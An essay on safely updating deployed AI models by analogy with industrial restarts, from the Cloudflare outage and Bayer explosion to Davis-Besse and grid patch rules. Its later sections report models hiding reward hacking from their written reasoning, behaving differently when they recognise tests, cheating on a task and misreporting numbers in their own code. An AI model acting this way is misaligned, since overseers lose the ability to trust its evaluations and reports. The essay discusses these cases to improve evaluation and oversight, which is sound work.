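The fix responded to a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall checks what people send to a website for signs of an attack, and holds the data in a temporary store, or buffer, while it does so. Engineers began raising the buffer's size from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default limit in a common type of React website, to protect as many customers as possible.

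During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. They turned the tool off because they didn't need it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic. They did this through a different system, which sends configuration changes to every server within seconds rather than in stages.

Turning off the tool exposed a bug that had been there for many years. The tool worked through a rule that made the software run a further set of test rules. Engineers disabled that rule with a "killswitch", which they had often used on other kinds of rule but never on this kind. The software correctly skipped the test rules, then looked for their results, which didn't exist, and failed. The bug affected customers who were on the older version of Cloudflare's software and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. The newer version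 didn't have the bug.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alarms led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors to almost every request.

The engineers had followed their standard procedure for the killswitch. Like the managers at Flixborough, they were making a change that looked minor, and they had a plausible reason to think it wouldn't affect customers. If a rule had sent every configuration change through stages, starting with 1% of the network, only about 0.3% of traffic would have failed, even though the engineers were wrong about the risk.

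Cloudflare already knew about this weakness. On 18 November, another change meant to protect customers had spread across the whole network and caused a longer outage. The company had promised to release configuration changes gradually, with health checks and a quick way to reverse them, but hadn't finished the work. It believed these measures would have helped on 5 December. After the second outage, it stopped all changes to its network until it had better protection.

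A fast system is useful because attackers don't wait for a four-day rollout, but it can still release changes in short stages. With the same percentages and five minutes at each stage, the old configuration would serve only about 12 minutes' worth of traffic. Cloudflare's alarms took three minutes to detect the fault across the whole network, so five-minute stages might have been enough if the alarms could also detect it in a small fraction of traffic. AI developers can use stages this short for faults that produce error messages, but a model that has become too agreeable produces none, so its stages need to last days.

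Cloudflare also planned to make its software "fail open" when it reads a corrupt configuration file, either by returning to a known good state or by letting traffic through without scoring it. AI developers should be careful about copying the second option, because if a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons let traffic through unchecked, every such request would reach the model.

### When it is safe to replace part of a running system

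Moving traffic is simple when each request takes a few seconds. Engineers stop sending new requests to a server, let it finish the ones it has, and replace it. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, defined the general condition for doing this safely, which they called quiescence. They treated a system as a set of components that carry out transactions with one another. A transaction is an exchange of messages that has to finish before the components' records agree again. A component is quiescent when:

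1. it is not in the middle of a transaction that it started
2. it will not start any new transactions
3. it is not serving a transaction that another component started
4. no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it

At that point the component's records are consistent and nothing is changing them, so engineers can pass them to a replacement. To reach this point, engineers have to hold back both the component and those that call on it. The method also requires every transaction to finish within a limited time.

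A chatbot's model has almost no unfinished work after each reply, but an agent may not reach that point for days. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that the company's agents might be anywhere in a task when an update is released, so its engineers keep the old and new versions running together and shift traffic gradually.

This protects unfinished tasks but prolongs exposure to the flaw. Suppose every task takes five days and the same number start each day. Even if all new tasks go straight to the fixed version, the flawed version has 2.5 days' worth of work left in the tasks under way. With the four-day staged rollout, the total rises to 4.89 days' worth.

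Switching versions in the middle of a task can be worse. van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, give the example of an agent that checks payments for fraud. A tool gives a payment a high risk score, 8 out of 10. Before the agent acts on the score, engineers release a version of the tool that scores from 0 to 100. The agent resumes, reads the tool's new description, takes the score to mean 8 out of 100 and lets the payment through. Nothing crashes, so staff have no reason to look for a fault. An agent could similarly misread a person's approval if the rules for granting approval changed while it was waiting.

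That example is invented, and van Dongen and Guardiani work for a company that sells software for this problem. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, produced a similar failure with real software. They used two versions of a connector that lets AI models work with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If a request for a new project doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4 makes the project private and version 1.3 makes it public. During a rollout or a rollback, version 1.3 can carry out a request that a model wrote for version 1.4, and code that should have been private becomes public.

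Kim and Kang recorded these requests without creating any real projects. They then compared several policies on six waiting requests. Under the other version, three of the projects would stay private and three would become public. Requiring the exact original version stopped all six requests. Approving the other version for everything completed all six, including the three that would make projects public. Their own method, which checks what each request would do, completed the three safe requests and blocked the rest. Six requests illustrate the difference but are too few to show how often the method would work. The problem also disappears if the request explicitly asks for a private project.

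van Dongen and Guardiani recommend that each task finish on the version where it started, with new tasks going to the latest one. This is a sensible default for ordinary updates, but it is awkward for safety modifications because the longest tasks stay on the flawed version. Some can last weeks if the agent is waiting for a person's approval. van Dongen and Guardiani would let staff deliberately move or restart tasks if the old version has a critical bug.

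A time limit like the ones for on-line maintenance would make this depend less on somebody's judgement on the day. The developer could let tasks finish on the old version for two days, then pause the rest at a safe point and move or restart them. It would set a shorter limit for a more dangerous flaw. For the worst flaws, it would stop the tasks immediately and accept losing some work.

### Memory from the old version

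Even after every task has moved, the fixed version may inherit notes and conversations that the flawed version wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one model takes over another's history partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks. The new model tended to pick up the old one's habits, such as how detailed its searches were and how often it mentioned checking its work. A stronger model generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history, even when the researchers compared only cases in which both models had got the same earlier tasks right and wrong.

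Summarising the history reduced the effect when a small model handed over to a larger one from the same family. The larger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. It still did better with a history of its own. But summaries also removed useful information and good habits. When the larger model handed over to the smaller one, summaries cut the smaller model's score from 28.6% to 14.7%.

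Choi and colleagues didn't test whether unsafe behaviour passes from one model to the next in the same way. It plausibly could, since a model that reads months of its predecessor's flattery has many examples to imitate. The effect may be small when the two versions are very similar, as they often are after a safety modification. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found almost no change in performance when variants of GPT-5 took over from one another for the last turn of a conversation. With other pairs, the new model sometimes stuck to its predecessor's answers instead of going back to the text they were based on. A corrected model could likewise repeat its predecessor's dangerous advice.

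Quiescence doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can wait until an agent's memory is consistent and nothing is changing it, and still copy bad advice into the new version. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a memory migration, in which developers test the new model on the old memory, completely rebuild the indexes the model uses to find relevant notes, and keep a protected copy of the original history where their policies allow it.

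For a safety modification, the developer also needs to know which notes the flawed version wrote. If each note is labeled with its date and the version that wrote it, staff can search the notes written while the flawed version was in use and correct or delete those the flaw affected. Without those labels, staff must either check every user's memory or leave some of the flaw's effects in place.

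## Checks before restart, and going back to the old version

Once a corrected version is ready, somebody has to decide that it is safe to use. Plants face the same decision before a restart, and in the United States the law specifies what they have to check. OSHA requires a pre-startup safety review for every new facility, and for a modified one if the modification is significant enough to change the plant's safety documents. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm four things:

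1. The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
2. Procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place and adequate.
3. The modification has gone through management of change. (At a new facility, a team must have analysed the hazards, and the employer must have dealt with its recommendations.)
4. Everyone involved in operating the process has finished their training.

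The timing matters as much as the list. Until the chemicals go in, correcting a mistake costs only time and money.

### Why restarts are dangerous

During a startup, operators have to bring the flows, levels, temperatures and pressures in large equipment to steady values. As the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *After Katrina* (2005) explains, many jobs go on at once, and people manually control many systems that normally run automatically.

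Process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation, according to 1995 guidelines by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, which took the figure from a 1992 collection of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Half of process safety incidents at refineries happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a July 2010 article by Ostrowski and Keim. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes both figures in *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*.

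The fivefold figure is therefore more than thirty years old and rests on unusually expensive accidents. It is also unclear whether it compares risk per hour or total numbers of incidents. The board adds that most incidents happen during startup, even though startup is only a small part of a plant's life. If an hour of startup were just five times as dangerous as a normal hour, most incidents would happen during startup only if a plant spent more than a sixth of its time starting up. If the figure compares total incidents instead, each hour of startup is far more than five times as dangerous. The refinery figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the infrequent events take. If they take 5% of the year, an hour of them is 19 times as likely as a normal hour to include an incident.

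The share is much lower among the board's own cases. Of the 38 significant incidents the board investigated from 1998 to September 2005, only three (8%) happened during the startup of continuous equipment, though those three killed 22 people. The 8% excludes startup accidents in batch processes, which the board also investigated, and its cases are not a random sample of accidents. All the evidence suggests that restarts are unusually dangerous, but none of it gives a number precise enough to use in a calculation.

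### Bayer and Texas City

In August 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after a long outage. The unit made methomyl, an ingredient of the insecticide Larvin. During the outage, Bayer had installed a new computerised control system and replaced a corroded 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater, which destroyed leftover methomyl by heating it in solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, so operators had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl. Otherwise, methomyl could build up and then decompose all at once.

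According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), Bayer did not apply its standard pre-startup review to the new control system. Staff also skipped a trial run of the residue treater with only solvent, which would have tested the instruments and left the vessel filled and heated. Automatic interlocks should still have kept methomyl out of a cold vessel. Control-room operators bypassed them during the startup, although this required a password they did not normally have.

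The vessel exploded on the night of 28 August. Control room staff had sent two employees to find out why the pressure in the vessel was rising, and both died. County officials told more than 40,000 people to shelter indoors. Debris hit the steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but the tank survived.

Every item in the legal review corresponds to something that went wrong at Bayer, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI service.

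| What the review must confirm | What happened at Bayer | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment matches the design | A solvent line lacked a valve, and nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment | The servers run exactly the weights, prompt and filters that testers examined |
| Procedures are adequate | Operators used an unapproved draft that did not cover the new controls | Staff have written instructions for responding to alarms and going back to the old version |
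| The change has gone through review | Staff made temporary changes without evaluating them | Reviewers have approved every change, including late ones |
| Training is complete | Operators had too little training on the new controls | The people on duty know what has changed and what a fault might look like |

Bayer's managers had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were shrinking and demand for Larvin had risen. A proper review would probably have found most of the problems while the vessel was still empty, but it could not have stopped operators from bypassing the interlocks afterwards. An AI developer faces a similar temptation if a new version's filters or alarms cause trouble during a release, so the engineers trying to get the version running should not be able to switch off those filters or alarms on their own.

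BP's refinery at Texas City had a far deadlier accident on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting part of a petrol-making unit after maintenance when they overfilled a distillation tower. Relief valves opened, flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst American industrial accident since 1990.

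The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) identifies failings including faulty instruments, a poor control display, too few operators, fatigue, weak training and bad communication between shifts. The startup procedure lacked important instructions, and operators were used to departing from it. BP had also put trailers near the unit during other maintenance work and had not cleared the area of nonessential people. Clearing the area is the precaution most like a staged rollout, which keeps most users away from a new version until it has run for a while.

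### What an AI developer can check

A computer can confirm that the servers hold exactly the files the testers examined, a closer match than any plant can achieve between its pipes and its drawings. But this shows only that the right model is running. To find out how it behaves, developers use offline evaluations (automated tests without users), expert testing and trials on a small share of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

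Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, shows how broad these checks have become. Anthropic tested whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, and how it handled users' wellbeing. Outside tests by METR were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from automated research was low. Results on the standard safety evaluations were mixed compared with the previous model's, and Anthropic released the new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers independent outside testing, as well as monitoring after launch.

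A mixed result would be harder to accept at a plant, where the safety documents contain drawings and exact limits. Bayer's residue treater had a maximum pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, and the liquid leaving it was supposed to contain no more than 0.5% methomyl. Anyone can compare a reading with those limits. A sound vessel that holds at a high pressure will also hold at a lower one, so one severe test covers a wide range of conditions. Prompts have no such order, and a model that refuses ten blunt requests for dangerous help might comply with a politely worded eleventh.

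Developers write descriptions of how their models should behave, but these can't list every possible conversation, and they depend on words such as "harmful", which people have to interpret case by case. Numerical results also require judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a biology exercise in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided the new model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed and thinks such decisions are usually good, but wanted to know how high the number would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise.

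It is reasonable to ask a developer to name its limit before running the test, because the developer then can't move the limit to suit the result. Reviewers can also argue about whether the limit is sensible while no launch depends on the answer. But any single number for a skill this complicated would be partly arbitrary, so experts would still have to examine results just below it.

### How many clean tests are enough

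Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests and each test is an independent, random request. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a developer to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a model with a failure rate of p would have to have no more than a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

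At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day. Showing that a service of this size fails less than once a day would take three billion tests without a failure, as many as the requests it handles in three days.

Judging the answers to 300,000 tests by hand, at five minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, so most of the judging has to be automatic. An automated grader that missed half of the failures would double the number of tests needed. One that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would produce about 300 false alarms for people to read.

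Developers can do better than this by testing the most dangerous kinds of request separately. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks about weapons, and the developer wants to show that the model gives dangerous help with fewer than one in 1,000 of those. That takes 3,000 tests on weapons requests without a failure, compared with 30 million on a random sample of all requests. But the method works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's required tests had no category for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update. The sample also has to resemble what users really ask, and random requests don't imitate attackers, who keep trying different wordings until one works.

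Expert testers are useful because they choose unusual requests and can recognise problems that no automated test measures. A company should therefore investigate even one worrying conversation, no matter if a thousand others were fine. If twenty experts have fifty conversations each and find nothing wrong, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate in such conversations is below 0.3%.

A trial on 1% of users provides much more evidence. If the system handles a billion requests a day, the trial covers ten million of them, and a fault in one request in 100,000 would occur about 100 times on the first day. But these failures affect real people, and the trial only reveals faults that users or monitoring staff notice. It is a poor way to look for a fault that could help someone build a weapon.

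### When the results are misleading

All these calculations assume that a clean result means good behaviour, but Google found a case in which a measure improved and the behaviour did not. In training, developers reward models for passing automated checks, and a model can learn shortcuts that pass the checks without properly doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

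*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same run, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The effect was measured in a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so its size may not carry over to larger runs.

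The figures also show that a simple word count can mislead badly. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model would mention about 89 of them. If shortcuts then became 26% more common, in line with the features in the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would mention about 80. The number mentioned would have fallen by only 10% and the total would have risen, while the word count suggested a 61% improvement.

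BP's managers made a similar mistake at Texas City. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* recounts that improving injury rates gave executives a false sense of security about the refinery. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to whether a tower is likely to overfill. The remedies differ because BP needed to measure a different hazard, while Google had a useful signal and damaged it by training on it. Google says this is why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. More generally, a developer should keep some of its release tests out of training, so that a better score is more likely to reflect better behaviour.

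A pipe holds the same pressure whether or not an inspector is present, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic looks for this with tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

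cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters a great deal. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the results are too optimistic. If it takes more risks because it treats the test as a game, they are too pessimistic.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task measured how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

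If the effect is general, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could measure 7% for something that happens 34% of the time in use. More tests of the same kind would share this bias, so even 300,000 clean results would show only how the model behaves in tests it can recognise. Developers should repeat some of their tests with and without clues that they are tests, and publish the difference. They can also test on copies of real requests, which contain fewer of these clues.

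peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the automated grader seemed to be raising false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had misreported some of the numbers in its own code. Expert testers should check what a model has done as well as reading its explanation.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

Since no set of tests can rule out a bad release, a developer's biggest advantage over a plant is being able to roll back. The old version is still intact, and engineers can return users to it by rerouting requests. Cloudflare reversed its faulty change within 24 minutes, and OpenAI took about a day to return users to the earlier GPT-4o. A refinery has to shut down again before anyone can start repairing a bad modification.

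Suppose a fault does $500,000 of harm a day and staff notice it after three days. If rollback takes one more day, the harm totals $2 million. If the developer has to leave the faulty version running for ten more days while it builds and tests a correction, the total is $6.5 million. Rollback prevents $4.5 million of harm, but $1.5 million of harm happens before staff notice the fault. Noticing it a day sooner would prevent as much harm as making the rollback instantaneous.

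Some of the earlier harm may also be permanent. Going back to the old version doesn't retrieve an email an agent has sent, or help a person who has already followed dangerous medical advice. The developer may have to contact affected users, which it can do only if it has kept suitable records.

Going back is also less attractive when the new version was a safety fix, because the old version still has the original flaw. In the earlier AI example, each fix prevents about $2,700 of harm a day, so withdrawing a bundle of six brings back roughly $16,400 of harm a day. If a fault in the new version does less harm than that, it is better to keep the new version until engineers can correct the fault. The old flaw may also do more harm than before, because attackers can learn what to look for from the announcement of the fix. If the fault is in a separate part, such as a filter, engineers may be able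 to return just that part to its old version and keep the other fixes.

The old version also has to work when somebody needs it. In October 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, injuring three people. Staff had shut the column down five weeks earlier and believed it was safely isolated, but leaking steam had been heating 1,200 gallons of a raw material left inside. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board advises plants to continue monitoring equipment that is on standby. An old model's weights don't decompose the way some chemicals do, but the tools and data formats around them change, and the servers that ran the model may be in use for something else. A developer that relies on rollback should practise it regularly and keep enough computing power available to run the old version.

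A developer with limited time for testing can spend less of it on faults that set off an alarm within minutes and do nothing permanent. It should spend more on faults that people would be slow to notice, and on actions by agents that can't be reversed. Restricting those actions during the first days of a release would also help, because staff could then withdraw a faulty version before it did anything permanent.

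None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't make people who have downloaded them switch to another version. The review before publication is therefore more final than the review before a plant restarts, since a plant can be shut down again.

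## Fixes that cannot wait for the next window

Operators can shut a plant down at any time, but an extra shutdown is expensive, so if they learn of a hazard between planned shutdowns, they may prefer to keep running until the next one. An AI developer has a similar choice when somebody finds a flaw in a deployed model. The earlier rule was to release a fix alone if waiting would do more harm than a separate release costs. That rule is hard to apply when the developer doesn't know how much harm the flaw is doing or hasn't finished the fix.

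### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio has a steel lid 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and connect to the machinery that moves the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode the lid if it leaks out.

After cracked nozzles turned up at a plant in South Carolina in 2001, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant's refuelling outage at the end of March 2002.

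*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes what happened next. The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September, NRC staff judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying. In late November, the agency drafted an order to shut it down, then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary.

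The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out, and bring the outage forward to 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials considered the measures "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. Staff expected the dedicated operator to reduce the risk significantly, but they learned only after approving the delay that this operator would also have other regular duties.

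When the outage began, inspectors found three cracked and leaking nozzles. On 6 March, during the repairs, one of them tipped against its neighbour. Workers cleared away the boric acid deposits to find out why. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, they found a cavity about five inches long and four to five inches wide, where only the stainless steel lining, about 3/8 of an inch thick, remained.

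The lining was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and a failure of the backup systems would then probably have led to a core meltdown. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years.

### The dispute over the risk estimate

The NRC had estimated the risk of waiting by multiplying two numbers. One was the yearly chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and the other was the chance that such a loss would damage the core:

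0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, which gives a probability of roughly 7 in a million. The NRC rounded the period down to a tenth of a year and got about 5 in a million.

Under its guidance on licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse any change that raised a plant's yearly risk of core damage by 10 in a million or more. GAO compared this limit with the yearly figure of 54 in a million and concluded that the risk was too high. In a letter printed with GAO's report, the NRC objected that the yearly figure was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for another year. Averaged over the year, the delay added about 5 in a million, which the guidance allowed.

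The NRC was right that a short delay adds less risk than a long one. But with this method, an operator could obtain seven such delays in a row, each apparently acceptable, and accumulate almost the whole 54 in a million. The average also understates the plant's risk during the delay. Its normal estimated risk was between 40 and 66 in a million a year, so the suspected cracks roughly doubled it.

More seriously, the estimate left out corrosion of the lid. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, said the NRC should have anticipated it from tests and from experience at French plants. They also criticised the agency for not calculating the estimate's uncertainty, which they thought would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value.

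The NRC replied that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the lid during earlier outages, and that leaks don't corrode a clean lid. Leaks at the six similar plants had left dry deposits without corroding the lids. The law requires owners to give the agency complete and accurate information, and an NRC task force later found that some of what FirstEnergy provided was inconsistent with the evidence. This explains the mistake, but the estimate still needed a wide margin. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of the nozzles, so nobody could be sure of the lid's condition.

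GAO found the decision process as weak as the estimate. The NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the records to settle the matter. The NRC also said its guidance was sufficient for the vast majority of cases, with senior managers deciding the rest.

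The NRC pointed out that an inspection on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. That is probably true, since the cavity had taken years to form. But the plant ran for 47 more days with only a thin lining over part of its reactor. GAO mainly objected to how the NRC had made its decision, and did not necessarily think the decision was wrong, given how little the agency knew at the time.

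In the NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations*, its task force called for inspectors to check whether schedules were influencing what plants did during outages, and to assess the safety implications of long-standing problems, repairs spread over several outages and deferred modifications. The NRC revised its inspection guidance on deferred modifications in September 2003 and on schedules in February 2004. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down.

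### When it is reasonable to wait

Davis-Besse had a risk estimate, interim measures, a deadline and a regulator with the power to refuse. The delay was still hard to defend because most of these safeguards were weak. A stronger version would have four conditions:

1. The estimate of the harm from waiting includes an upper limit that allows for anything nobody has checked.
2. An interim measure is already working, and somebody independent has confirmed that it reduces the risk.
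3. Permission to wait expires on a fixed date. Any extension requires a new decision, which counts the risk already taken.
4. Somebody who would not bear the cost of stopping can refuse, without first having to prove that the hazard is real.

The last condition addresses a problem that the NRC created for itself. According to GAO, the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. (The NRC replied that it did not drop the order for lack of legal grounds.) An AI developer that waits for proof of injury before restricting a model may wait a long time, because people injured by following bad advice may never report it. Whoever wants to leave the flaw in place should therefore have to show that waiting is safe.

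An interim measure can change the answer to whether a fix should go out alone. Suppose a flaw does H of harm a year and the next window is w years away. An interim measure removes a fraction m of the harm but costs users C a year, for example by blocking legitimate requests. If a separate release costs K, the fix can wait when:

((1 − m)H + C)w < K

In the earlier AI example, K is $200,000. If a flaw does $10 million of harm a year and the next window is 20 days away, waiting with no interim measure allows about $548,000 of harm. That is more than K, so the fix should go out alone. A filter that prevents 80% of the harm and costs users $500,000 a year reduces the total, including the filter's cost, to about $137,000, so the fix can wait. But if the flaw might be doing five times as much harm as the developer thinks, the total with the filter could be $575,000. In that case, the developer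 should release the fix at once or find a better interim measure.

### The 35-day rule for power companies

Power companies in North America have a routine for postponing security fixes under CIP-007, a cybersecurity standard for the computers that help run the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it in the United States.

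*Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation by Texas RE, which enforces the standards in Texas, explains that a company must evaluate the security patches released since its last evaluation at least once every 35 days. For each patch that applies to its systems, the company then has another 35 days to install the patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan. A company could therefore take up to 70 days to install or plan for a patch released just after an evaluation.

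The company has to state in the plan what it will do about the weakness and when it will finish. Texas RE explains that a designated senior manager, or that manager's delegate, must approve any change or extension to the timeframe. The plan therefore provides an interim measure and an expiry date, but no independent person can refuse the timeframe or a change to it, because the company sets the timeframe and the manager works for the company.

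The rule also makes no allowance for how dangerous a flaw is. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that the rule is hugely expensive for the security it provides, because companies have to deal with every applicable patch even if the flaw poses no risk. This objection gets stronger as the number of patches rises. An AI developer with a release every 23 days could avoid most of the paperwork, since an ordinary fix already has a release date. It would need a written plan only for a dangerous flaw or a fix that will miss the next window.

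For most companies, CIP-007-6 is still in force in December 2026. FERC approved its successor, CIP-007-7.1, in March in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and the new version becomes mandatory in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but FERC's formula is the first quarter to begin 24 months after 26 May 2026, which seems to give 1 July. Since 26 November 2026, companies have been able to switch early if they notify their regional body.

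Several of the new standards let a company whose equipment cannot meet a requirement choose an equally effective alternative on its own. FERC worried that nobody outside the company would know, so its order told NERC to set criteria for these exceptions, make companies report them, and send FERC a yearly summary. It did not require approval in advance. An AI developer could similarly publish how many known safety flaws have passed their planned repair date. This would be a weaker check than letting an outsider refuse a delay, but it would show outsiders if the developer habitually postponed repairs.

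### Temporary restrictions on an AI service

An AI developer has more ways to reduce a hazard temporarily than a plant operator does, because it can restrict one part of the service while the rest keeps running. O'Brien and colleagues call these restrictions deployment corrections and sort them into five classes.

| Class | Examples | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block known abusers, or serve only approved customers | A few identifiable people are causing the harm |
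| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts an hour | The harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced misinformation |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, or limit what an agent can do without approval | The dangerous outputs or actions are easy to recognise |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing | The model is safe enough for some purposes but not others |
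| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Narrower restrictions can't contain the hazard |

A company can combine the classes. In one hypothetical case from the paper, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents far more practical, and criminals start using them to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards against them.

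A cap like this works well when abusers send far more prompts than ordinary users. If ordinary users send 20 prompts an hour and an abuser's agents send 2,000, a cap of 100 doesn't affect the ordinary users and cuts the abuser's output by 95%. But the abuser can get back to 2,000 by opening 19 more accounts, so the developer also has to make accounts hard to obtain. A cap also doesn't help when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

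In another imagined case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. A partial restriction is safe only if attackers can't easily move to whatever remains open.

Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of offensive output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. They worry that companies will hesitate longer once many other products rely on a model, especially if customers might move to a competitor. This is a good reason to decide in advance what will trigger each restriction. They suggest imposing some restrictions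 automatically, for failures that develop too fast for people to respond, and letting staff impose others by hand when the monitoring misses something.

Interim measures need testing too. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began when engineers made a quick change to support an urgent security fix. A developer can reduce this danger by building and testing its restrictions in advance, so that staff only have to switch one on in an emergency.

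### Patching a model with a learned prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an interim way to correct a model's behaviour between major releases without changing its weights. A language model converts each piece of text it receives into a vector, a list of numbers. The patch is a set of extra vectors that the software places in front of every request. These vectors act like an instruction, but training sets their numbers directly, and they need not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, a patch of 50 vectors contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

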